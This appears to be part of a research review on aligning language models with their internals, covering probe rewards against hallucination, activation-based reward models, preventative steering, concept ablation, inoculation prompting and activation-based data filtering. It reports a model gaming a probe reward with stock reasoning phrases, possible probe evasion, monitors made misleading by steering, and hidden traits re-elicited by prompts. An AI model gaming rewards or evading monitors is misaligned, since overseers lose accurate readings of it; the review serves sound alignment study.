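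1. The model answers a batch of factual prompts.
2. The first two probes find the claims in each answer and flag those with at least a 70% probability of being false.
3. In a separate context, the model sees a flagged claim, chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short repair. It does this 32 times per claim.
4. The original Gemma reads each repair as text and checks that it is legible, specific and does what it declares. Repairs that fail these checks get a reward of 0 or −0.2.
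5. The correction or retraction probe scores the rest.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring repairs of each claim more likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues made it pay less. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the scores from the correction and retraction probes, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p_c), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\mathrm{clip}(p_r - \lambda)$$

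where clip limits a value to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. Here $\lambda$ is a surcharge that rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs. With a surcharge of 0.1 and a probe score of 0.9 for each, the correction earns 0.90 and the retraction 0.52. A correction that is too vague can earn at most 0.65.

### Reading a frozen copy

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text that the trained model has written, and all four probes read the copy's activations. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, explains that this keeps gradients from flowing through the probes into the trained model, though using the scores only as numbers would already do that. The frozen copy also prevents changes in the trained model's own activations from raising the score. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty can be enough to cause such changes.

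The trained model could still learn to write repairs that the probes overrate, but the evidence suggests that most of the improvement was real. Gemini graded the repairs of false claims. The share graded as successful corrections rose from 4% before training to 17% after, and the share graded as proper retractions rose from 13% to 36%. Selecting repairs with the reward probes also gave equally good results whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model, so training had not made them useless as monitors.

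But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so this evaluation would miss any mistakes Gemini makes consistently. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer.

In their full results, the classification probe wrongly flags about one true claim per answer. Training reduced the share of these claims that the model maintained from 37% to less than 1%, probably because the reward scheme gave credit for corrections and retractions but none for maintaining a correct claim.

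### How much of the 58% needs the probes at run time

The main result is a 58% fall in hallucination, which the trained model achieves only when the probes run alongside it. The probes flag claims as the model writes. For each flagged claim, the model produces 32 candidate repairs, and the reward probes help choose one. The system inserts that repair into the answer, and the model continues from there. The table compares this setup with simpler ones.

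| Arrangement | Fall in hallucination |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and inserted repairs | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and repairs listed separately | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and inserted repairs | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 58% |

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model without repairs made 15.8. Inserting repairs reduced the number to 9.6, because the model makes fewer false claims after reading a correction. The total falls to about 7.4 if successful repairs are counted as removed errors and true claims that repairs made false are counted as new ones.

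So 48 of the 58 percentage points disappear if the developer deletes the probes after training. Training still adds about 26 points to what the same setup achieves with the original model. The 10% that remains without probes is a by-product, because the reward covered only the repairs, not the answers in which the false claims first appeared.

The probes also missed many errors. At run time, they caught 56% of the false claims when repairs were inserted, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

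### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost at least $344,064 for the first 300 training steps. That assumes one search for each of the 32,768 repairs per step, at $35 per thousand searches. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. Gemini checked the five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price per search, that comes to nearly $60,000. With this cost included, the saving for a single training run would be between fivefold and sixfold, and it would grow if the developer reused the probes.

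A cheaper alternative would be to ask Gemma to grade its own repairs in writing. When Gemma wrote 256 candidate repairs for each claim, using probes to choose among them repaired 34% of the false claims that had been caught, compared with 22% when Gemma scored the candidates from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made hallucination worse. The probes had the advantage of Gemini's labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the activations themselves.

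General ability changed little. Across ten standard benchmarks, scores moved by a point or less, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made as many checkable claims per answer as before, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Inserting repairs derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the model correctly fixed a detail of a Supreme Court case, later denied knowing the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

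### A good probe that failed as a reward

A probe that is good at choosing between answers can still be a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same kind of arithmetic game that Fel and colleagues used. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

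They then made the probe's score the only reward. In two runs from different starting models, the score rose to 0.99 while accuracy on new problems fell, from 55% to 24% in one run and from 29% to 7% in the other. In the second run, every response eventually contained at least three marks of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step" or "therefore", compared with 15% of responses from a model trained on correct answers. These marks were correlated with correctness in the probe's training data, and the model learned to produce them without solving the problem.

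Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to giving the model "gradient access" to the probe, but the score entered training as a plain reward, so the model had no gradient access in the usual sense. They ran the probe on a separate copy of the model, which they reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round rather than keeping it permanently frozen as in RLFR. A permanently frozen copy would probably not have prevented the failure, because the probe was already scoring a style of writing as if it were correctness.

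The probes' training data may explain much of the difference between the arithmetic result and RLFR's. RLFR's correction probe learned from about 72,000 successful corrections and 357,000 failed ones, all written for the same purpose and in much the same form, so style alone predicted success poorly. The arithmetic probe's training data did not separate style from correctness in this way. RLFR also used text judges to block some easy exploits and a much stronger penalty for drifting from a reference model. No experiment has tested these factors separately, and the arithmetic result comes from one small model on one task.

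Accuracy held up when Yeung and Ramaswamy used the same probe in two more limited ways. In the first, they multiplied its score by the reward from an exact checker, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the second, they used the probe only to choose which four of eight responses the model would learn from, and the model wrote half as many answers per response. Neither method improved accuracy by a statistically reliable amount.

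### Reward models built from activations

RLFR uses probes to detect false claims and successful repairs. Other researchers use activations to improve the general-purpose reward model in preference training, and their methods differ considerably.

Activation Reward Models, which Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, turn an existing language model into a judge with at most 130 labelled examples. The method averages the outputs of the judge's attention heads over the examples and searches for the heads that matter most. It then inserts the averages at those heads while the judge answers whether a new response meets a stated criterion. The reward is the probability that the judge's next word is "Yes":

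$$s(y\mid x) = P(\text{“Yes”}\mid x, y, \text{criterion};\ \text{inserted activations})$$

This method steers the judge. The score comes from the judge's output, and the method doesn't use the activations of the model that a developer wants to align. The 2025 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports that steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, from 72% to 77%. Giving the judge eight examples in its prompt raised it to 75%. The experiments measured how well the method judges responses, so they don't show how training on its scores would affect a model.

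*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs preferred and rejected answers through the model to be aligned, before alignment training, and records which sparse autoencoder features are active at the last token. It selects the 128 features that occur most disproportionately in preferred answers and the 128 that occur most disproportionately in rejected ones. For a new answer, it measures how far the activation points in the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the measurements into one score.

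The alignment experiments used SparseRM to filter training data rather than to supply a reward. The model generated pairs of answers, and SparseRM discarded those in which the supposedly better answer scored lower. Ordinary DPO then trained the model on the remaining pairs, so the internals affected training through the choice of data. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on a safety test was 78.1% without filtering, 78.7% with a standard reward model as the filter, and 79.9% with SparseRM. SparseRM had 0.13 million trainable parameters, and the standard reward model had 81 million.

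R2M, short for Real-Time Aligned Reward Model, is the only one of these methods that reads the model while it changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, start from a common weakness of RLHF: the reward model stays fixed while the policy's responses move away from the text it learned from. They therefore give the reward model a second input, the policy's own last-layer activations. If $H$ is the reward model's usual summary of a response and $\hat H$ is a version that also draws on the policy's activations, the score depends on

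$$H_{\text{fin}} = \omega(t)\,H + \big(1-\omega(t)\big)\,\hat H$$

The weight $\omega(t)$ starts at 1 and falls during training, so the policy's activations gain influence gradually. After each update to the policy, a short step retrains the part of the reward model that combines the two inputs. This step needs no new human labels because it uses the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as a preference pair.

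With LLaMA3-8B, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. Replacing the policy's activations with random noise gave a win rate of 26.4%, and retraining only the reward model's final layer, without the activations, gave 31.8%, so the activations contributed useful information. But because the policy's own activations affect its reward, changes in them could raise the score without improving the text. RLFR rules this out by using a frozen copy.

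### Where an ordinary reward model ends

An ordinary reward model scores text in much the same way as a linear probe, so the phrase "activation-based reward", read literally, also covers most preference training. The usual difference is that developers train all or a substantial part of the network behind a reward model on preferences, but leave the network behind a probe unchanged.

The frozen copy that protects RLFR against one kind of obfuscation also makes it more like standard RLHF. Since the copy never changes, its probe scores depend only on the prompt and the text, just as an ordinary reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ does. R2M's reward is $r_\phi(x,y,h)$, where $h$ comes from the current policy, so the same text can receive a different reward later in training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge part of RLFR's likeness to RLHF by classifying their pipeline as a form of learning rewards from labelled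 data. They also argue that small probes on existing features leave less room for spurious solutions than a full reward model does.

A forecasting question therefore needs to distinguish ordinary reward models from methods that use internals. The distinction could depend on which model's activations the method reads, which layer they come from, or whether the score represents an identified property. The table shows the result of each test.

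| Method | Reads the trained model or an unaltered copy | Reads a layer before the last | Measures an identified property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | No | No | No, only overall preference |
| RLFR | Yes | Yes | Yes, false claims and successful repairs |
| SparseRM | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| R2M | Yes | No | No |
| Activation Reward Models | Only if the model judges itself | Alters attention heads, reads the output | Only if the criterion names one |

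**Whose activations.** This test excludes ordinary reward models only if "copy" means one whose weights the developer has not since trained on the reward labels, because many reward models start as copies of the model being aligned. Two awkward cases remain. Prasad and colleagues note that RLFR's probes could read a different model from the one being trained. RLFR would then fail the test, although little else about it would have changed. Conversely, a developer could fit a small preference predictor to a frozen copy's activations just to save money, and it would pass. Liu and colleagues built such a predictor as a comparison for SparseRM.

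A test could classify methods by which layer they read. Layer numbers are easy to check but are a poor guide to what a method does. The test excludes R2M, which depends on the policy's internals more directly than any of the others. It would also include an ordinary reward model if the developer attached its scoring layer one step earlier.

**Whether the direction has an identified meaning** comes closest to what people usually mean by interpretability, but labeling a probe doesn't establish what it measures. The arithmetic probe was supposed to detect correct answers, and training revealed how much it relied on stock phrases. SparseRM's selected features classified preferences with 90–94% accuracy, but random directions achieved 88–93%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on finding meaningful features. A resolver would need evidence of this kind for every method, and many papers will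 not provide it.

The first test is the most practical for resolution criteria, because a method's description normally states which network it reads. R2M counts under this test, which is reasonable because the policy's activations help determine its reward. The criteria should also specify whether a general preference predictor on a frozen copy counts. Otherwise, a more efficient way of building ordinary reward models could resolve the question.

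### The four facts for feature rewards

RLFR's probes read a frozen copy of the starting model during training and the trained model at run time. Their scores are used in the reward, and the first two probes also select training data by determining which claims the model practises repairing. Weight updates push up the reward probes' scores only by changing the text the model writes, and the reward doesn't directly encourage the model to evade the probes that detect false claims. The deployed model keeps the new weights, but a developer who wants more than the 10% improvement has to deploy the probes too.

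This stage uses no preference pairs. It starts from a model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, so RLFR adds to earlier post-training rather than replacing it. By contrast, SparseRM and R2M work inside preference optimisation. SparseRM filters the data, and R2M changes the reward model.

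## Preventative steering with persona vectors

In preventative steering, a developer who has to fine-tune a model on data that might make it sycophantic adds a steering vector for sycophancy to the model's activations throughout training and removes the vector afterward. The model should end up less sycophantic than it would have been without the vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares the method to a vaccine. Unlike a deception penalty or a feature reward, this method doesn't turn activations into a score for training to lower or raise.

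### Extracting a persona vector

Anthropic's pipeline starts from the name of a trait and a short description. It generates instructions that bring out the trait and its opposite, then compares the model's activations while it follows each kind. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used this procedure for the trait "evil":

1. The model answers a set of provocative questions under two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One begins "You are an evil assistant" and the other reads "You are a helpful assistant".
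2. Another language model scores every answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair only if the answer under the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the other answer scores below 50.
3. They take the difference in means, the average activation on the evil answers minus the average on the helpful ones, leaving out the prompts. This gives one vector $v$ per layer.

Researchers can check a persona vector by adding it to a running model. When Anthropic did this, the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

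The procedure fails if the model won't follow instructions to show the trait. Qwen3-4B refused nearly every instruction to be evil, and none of its 1,000 answers counted as evil. Grant and colleagues instead had it process evil answers that a larger Qwen model had written, and averaged its activations on those.

### Supplying the trait during fine-tuning

If $f_\ell$ is the computation at layer $\ell$, preventative steering changes that layer's output during training to

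$$\tilde h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \alpha v$$

at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector stays fixed while ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights. After training, the developer sets $\alpha$ to zero.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model no longer has to change its own personality to fit the data, because the vector already supplies the change. A simplified picture with a single number makes this concrete. Let $a$ be how far the model's own activations point along the evil vector, $s$ the amount that steering adds, and $a^*$ the total at which the model predicts the training text best. Fine-tuning moves the total towards $a^*$, so the model's own share ends near

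$$a \approx a^* - s$$

Suppose the model starts at 0 and the evil training text fits best at 10. Without steering, training moves the model to 10. If steering supplies 6, training adds only 4. If steering supplies 14, training lowers the model's own value to −4. With that same steering, a model that started at 10 would also end at −4, so steering should be able to remove an existing trait as well as prevent a new one.

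### Trait scores, general ability and side effects

Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets built to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. One dataset contained wrong answers to school maths problems, and training on it unexpectedly produced all three traits. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault in the training data leads to general bad behaviour. Subtracting the persona vector after training reversed the changes in these traits but made the models less capable. Adding it during training limited the changes with little or no loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

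Protection depends heavily on the steering strength, $\alpha$. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers, which raised its evil score from 0 to 92. With steering at one layer, the score reached 33 at $\alpha=2$ and 3 at $\alpha=9$. But strong steering can also keep the model from learning harmless habits, which MMLU would not detect. In another experiment, they put all the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. Without steering, 98% of the letters in the trained model's answers were capitals. The share fell to 58% at $\alpha=2$ and 11% at $\alpha=9$.

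Some of Anthropic's researchers later studied a more ordinary use of fine-tuning, teaching a model new facts. Fine-tuning on facts from after a model's training cutoff can also make it more likely to invent things, since new facts and invented ones are both statements it previously had no basis for. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 such facts, each phrased in 20 ways, and its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%. When they used the hallucination vector to bring invention back to its original level, subtracting the vector after training reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while adding it during training left accuracy at 79%.

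The same researchers also tested steering while training on correct medical answers, which don't teach the trait. Steering hardly affected MMLU scores, but it pushed sycophancy and hallucination below the model's normal levels, to about zero, so the vector changes the model even when there is no trait shift to prevent.

MMLU is a narrow test of side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured refusals in three models. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent, but refusals changed a great deal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, from 72% to 4%, though hallucination was still at 77%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals,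 so steering may mostly have undone that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the success rate on HarmBench from 8% to 12%, but a different test showed a slight improvement. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small changes may be noise.

Hallucination seems hard to prevent this way. Grant and colleagues reduced it only from 99 to 86, even at $\alpha=9$. The experiment with new facts worked better, possibly because it steered at every layer instead of one, or because its data contained true statements rather than invented ones.

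### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) also alters the forward pass during training, but it deletes a concept from the activations. For a direction $u$ of length 1, it replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

Later layers then receive a zero component along $u$, whatever the model computed there. No gradient flows back along $u$ either, so fine-tuning has to fit the data without using the concept.

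Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) sets a model's activations along a chosen direction to zero during training. If the activations normally sit at −4 along the evil direction, this shifts them 4 units toward evil, as preventative steering would. Anthropic's researchers suspected that this explained why CAFT worked against evil and sycophancy. CAFT also blocks gradients along the chosen direction, so its developers tested the idea on two models by changing the activations as usual but letting the gradients through. One model did almost as well as with full CAFT, but the other became as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit for the second model. Nobody has yet explained why the models differ.

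CAFT requires researchers to label the concept in advance. A variant in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) infers the concept's direction from how fine-tuning changes the weights. It then edits the weight gradients and leaves the activations alone, so the model can still use the concept where it is helpful. A forecasting question that counts only methods that edit activations would include CAFT and exclude this variant, although both use knowledge of the model's internals to prevent the same kind of learning.

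### Asking for the trait in a prompt

Inoculation prompting is meant to give the same protection through a written instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that passed one visible test but failed on other inputs. They added a request for this kind of code to every training prompt. When tested without the request, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer of these hacks than a model trained on the unmodified prompts.

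In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This is close to Anthropic's explanation of preventative steering, and Wichers and colleagues note that preventative steering can be seen as a variant of inoculation prompting that modifies activations instead of prompts.

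A prompt is easier to use than a vector because it needs no access to the model's internals, but its effect is harder to predict. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording could still matter a lot. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against sycophancy much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

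### How steering and prompting change the training signal

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same malicious answers. To make the comparison fair, they looked for settings at which both methods blocked the harmless capital letters about equally. They settled on a steering strength of 2 and a set of three prompts, from which they drew one at random for each training example.

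| Measurement | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 92 | 33 | 32 |
| Evil score if the model was already evil (92) before training | 91 | about 30 | about 90 |
| Prediction loss on the evil text before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Training pressure along the evil vector | +0.012 | −0.021 | +0.002 |
| Shift of activations along the evil vector after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

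The training pressure is the cosine between the evil vector and the direction gradient descent would move the activations at the start of training. A positive value means training strengthens the trait.

The two methods protected a fresh model about equally well, but only steering removed a trait the model already had. In tests where the model had learned the trait less thoroughly, a single fixed prompt also removed some of it, but always far less than steering did.

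The losses differ as well. The prompts made the evil text easier to predict, which fits the idea that they make it less surprising. Steering at this strength made the text harder to predict, about as much as a random vector of the same length did. The explanation lies in how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to the steering strength:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\alpha} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}\cdot v$$

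Gradient descent also moves the model's own activations towards evil while a stronger vector would still lower the loss, and away from evil once a stronger vector would raise it. The direction changed at a strength of about 0.75. Above that, the vector adds more evil than the text requires, as in the simplified picture when steering adds 14 and the text requires only 10.

That picture is far from complete, because at $\alpha=1$, past the turning point, the trained model still scored 63 for evil. Grant and colleagues also tested the effect of the pressure along this direction without any steering. When they forced it to point away from evil at every layer, the model scored 0.5 after one pass through the malicious data, instead of the usual 90. When they forced it towards evil, the model scored 98 even on harmless data. But when they removed the pressure entirely, an unsteered model became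 just as evil as before, and a steered model's score rose only from 24 to 43. So the reversed pressure explains only part of steering's effect. This result contrasts with the CAFT experiment in which blocking the gradients alone recovered most of the benefit, although that experiment used different directions and a different task.

Inoculation prompting is less well understood, since no such account exists for it yet, but it protected better than steering in some of the other settings. For example, the evil score in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1 with inoculation prompting and 56 with steering.

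### Hidden traits without a detector

Obfuscation usually arises because training rewards a low reading on a detector. Preventative steering gives the model no such reward, but it can still make a detector misleading, because a persona vector is also a detector. Anthropic proposes measuring a model's activations along the vector to notice when the model's personality is changing.

After preventative steering, the activations of Grant and colleagues' model were 7.0 lower along the evil vector than those of the starting model. A developer monitoring this number would conclude that the model had become less evil, but its evil score had risen from 0 to 33. A model trained with inoculation prompts had a similar evil score, but its activations shifted slightly in the expected direction. The conclusion about monitoring is an inference from these shifts, which Grant and colleagues present as evidence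 about the mechanism. The shifts are also averages, so the steered model's evil answers may still lie higher along the vector than its harmless ones. If they do, resetting the monitor's threshold would make it work again.

Behavioural tests can also miss part of the trait. Grant and colleagues normally tested their models with the system prompt used in training. When they switched to the model's default prompt, the steered model's evil score fell from 33 to 5, while the undefended model's fell by only 7 points. Testing only with the default prompt would therefore have missed most of the trait that remained in the steered model.

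Inoculation prompting has produced more extreme cases. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time on average. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

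One reason may be that the model learns the trait but ties it to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that this accounts for part of the apparent protection, and that varying the prompt's wording reduces the problem. Experiments by Grant and colleagues partly support this. The evil score was 2 with a single fixed prompt, 32 with three prompts, and 76 with ten. However, irrelevant prompts gave almost no protection, so a fixed cue isn't enough by itself.

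Activations can help find the prompts that bring a trait back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce hidden states closer to those under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicts recovery better than similarity between the prompts' text. Early comparisons suggest that steered models are less prone to such relapses than inoculated ones, but they mostly tested prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt or the instructions used to derive the vector, so they could have missed other kinds of trigger.

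### Why the method is hard to count

Nearly all the experiments add preventative steering to supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preferences for it to supplement or replace. *VSPO* (2026) is an exception, because it builds vector steering into the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. In principle, a developer could also steer a model during DPO. Whatever training it accompanies, the method limits the harm that training would do rather than teaching good behaviour, so a forecaster who asks what mainly aligned a model may not want to count it.

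Whether preventative steering counts also depends on the question's wording. It would count under a criterion that requires information from activations to affect the weight updates, but not under one that requires a "signal" or "score" from activations, because nothing grades the model's internals. The information does affect the result. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on text in pirate dialect, steering with the pirate vector reduced the trait score from 95 to 3, while a random vector of the same length reduced it only to 89.

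The hardest comparison is with inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues recommend partly because it requires no intervention on internals. In the experiments with malicious answers, the inoculation prompts came from the same set of instructions that had produced the evil vector. Adding these instructions to the training prompts counts as changing the data, but preventative steering counts as using internals because it has the model follow them once, averages its activations and adds the result during training. The two methods have the same purpose, and on a fresh model they gave the same amount of protection.

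Developers may well prefer inoculation prompting to preventative steering. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting in production, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If that becomes the standard way to keep unwanted traits out of a model, the use of internals will not rise, even though the idea behind preventative steering will have spread. Inspecting the released model wouldn't show which method was used, since it contains neither the vector nor the prompt, so whoever resolves the forecast would have to rely on what the developer discloses.

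### The four facts for preventative steering

The method computes the vector once, from the starting model's activations before training, and keeps it fixed. During training, the vector is added to the activations in the forward pass. The weights are updated only to predict the training text, but at high steering strengths the updates also push the model's activations away from the trait. The deployed model keeps the changed weights and runs without the vector. As with a probe, a developer who wants to keep the vector as a monitor has to test it again.

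## Selecting training data with model internals

Preventative steering limits what a model learns from bad examples. A developer can also look for those examples before training starts. The developer runs each candidate example through a model, computes a score from the model's activations, and uses the score to decide whether to drop the example, correct its label, change its weight or move it to a different point in the training order. Training then proceeds as usual.

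The score can be a projection onto a vector, which tests for a property the developer already has in mind. It can also come from SAE features, which sometimes reveal patterns nobody thought to look for.

### One preference pair

The developers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, published checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the checkpoints from before and after DPO. When a harmful request includes a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the earlier checkpoint usually refuses, but the later one complies far more often. Both refuse when the request has no formatting instruction. Something in the preference data apparently caused the change.

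To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire collected 150 requests of this kind that the earlier version refused and the later one complied with. It ran both responses through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's. The mean of the 150 differences is a vector $v$ that points from refusing towards complying.

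The training set has about 378,000 preference pairs. In one, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred answer is the poem, and the rejected answer is a refusal.

1. The earlier version of the model processes the prompt with each answer, which gives two average activations, $\bar h_w$ for the poem and $\bar h_l$ for the refusal.
2. The difference $\bar h_w - \bar h_l$ represents what the pair rewards.
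3. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and $v$:

$$s = \frac{(\bar h_w - \bar h_l)\cdot v}{\|\bar h_w - \bar h_l\|\,\|v\|}$$

4. The developer ranks all the pairs by score and decides what to do with those at the top.

This pair scores 0.58, one of the five highest in the dataset. The pair with the lowest score, −0.63, has a refusal as its preferred answer.

When DPO training starts, the policy is identical to the starting model, so $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are both zero and the pair pushes probability from the refusal to the poem with strength $\beta/2$. Dropping the pair removes this push, halving the pair's weight halves it, and swapping the labels reverses it.

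Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and repeated the DPO stage. Harmful responses to 120 test prompts fell by 63%. Swapping the labels on the same pairs instead reduced them by 78%, with a small loss on a maths test. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and a cruder filter that removed the data from the four worst produced the largest reduction, 84%. The internals helped to identify those four models, but the filter itself needed only a record of which model wrote each answer.

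The vector may measure willingness to comply more than harm. Several of the highest-scoring pairs reward crude comedy, and one of the lowest-scoring pairs rewards refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. A filter that keeps pairs like the last one could teach the model to refuse needlessly, although filtering did not worsen its results on XSTest, which measures needless refusals.

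### Compared with a judge that reads the text

For comparison, Goodfire had the language model GPT-5-mini rank the same pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. The probe achieved the largest reduction overall, but GPT-5-mini and a gradient-based method both did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

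The $30 does not include the cost of building the probe. To find suitable requests, Goodfire started with 8,000 prompts, sampled 100 responses to each from both versions of the model, with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score them all. That comes to about 3.2 million responses, roughly four times as many as in the preference dataset. The probe is therefore cheap only if the developer reuses it or can find examples more cheaply.

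The two methods also had different information. The vector came from examples of the exact failure, while the judge scored toxicity in general. Goodfire could collect those examples only because a DPO-trained model already existed. Comparing the vector with a judge shown the same 150 examples would be a fairer test of what the activations add.

Persona vectors can flag training data before a model is trained on it. Anthropic scored conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats with language models, by "projection difference", an estimate of how much training on an example would strengthen a trait. It then fine-tuned models on high-scoring, random and low-scoring examples. The high-scoring examples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low-scoring examples usually produced less.

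The pattern held even after a language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait. The remaining examples included answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination, and romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector. This result is better evidence than the cost comparison that activations contain information a text filter misses. However, the language model was only asked to find examples that displayed a trait, and it might do better if asked to predict what training on each example would teach.

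### Finding out what a dataset rewards

A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset has no vector to start from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to describe seven preference datasets without choosing any properties in advance. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's text embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) from the other's. An SAE with only 32 features, about four of them active per pair, split these differences into separate concepts. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

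The datasets contradicted each other. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request reduced the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with violent or illegal requests reduced it by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may be trained in opposite directions on the same behaviour. The features predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.67, against 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text, so they captured much but not all of what drives the votes.

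Movva and colleagues then took the LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the labels of up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. That is a large effect for so few labels, but the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. They also didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave.

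They compared their features with principles proposed by a language model that read the pairs. Among the top 50 from each method, 43 of the SAE features and 28 of the language model's principles predicted preferences to a statistically significant degree. The language model's principles didn't include LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 of its principles remained significant when the regression included both sets, so the language model also found things that the SAE had missed.

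Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such patterns in the activations of the model they were about to train. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers and trained an SAE on its layer 24. They ran Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, through the model and grouped features that tended to be active together. For each group, they measured whether preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones, and in which parts of the dataset. They used these differences to predict what DPO would teach the model.

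After DPO, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in how much each group of features had changed in the model's responses. For predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures need some caution because the same SAE supplied the predictions and the measurements, and the test prompts came from Dolci. A behaviour that the SAE did not represent would not have lowered either figure. Separate safety benchmarks confirmed one of the main predictions, that training on Dolci would make the model comply with more harmful requests.

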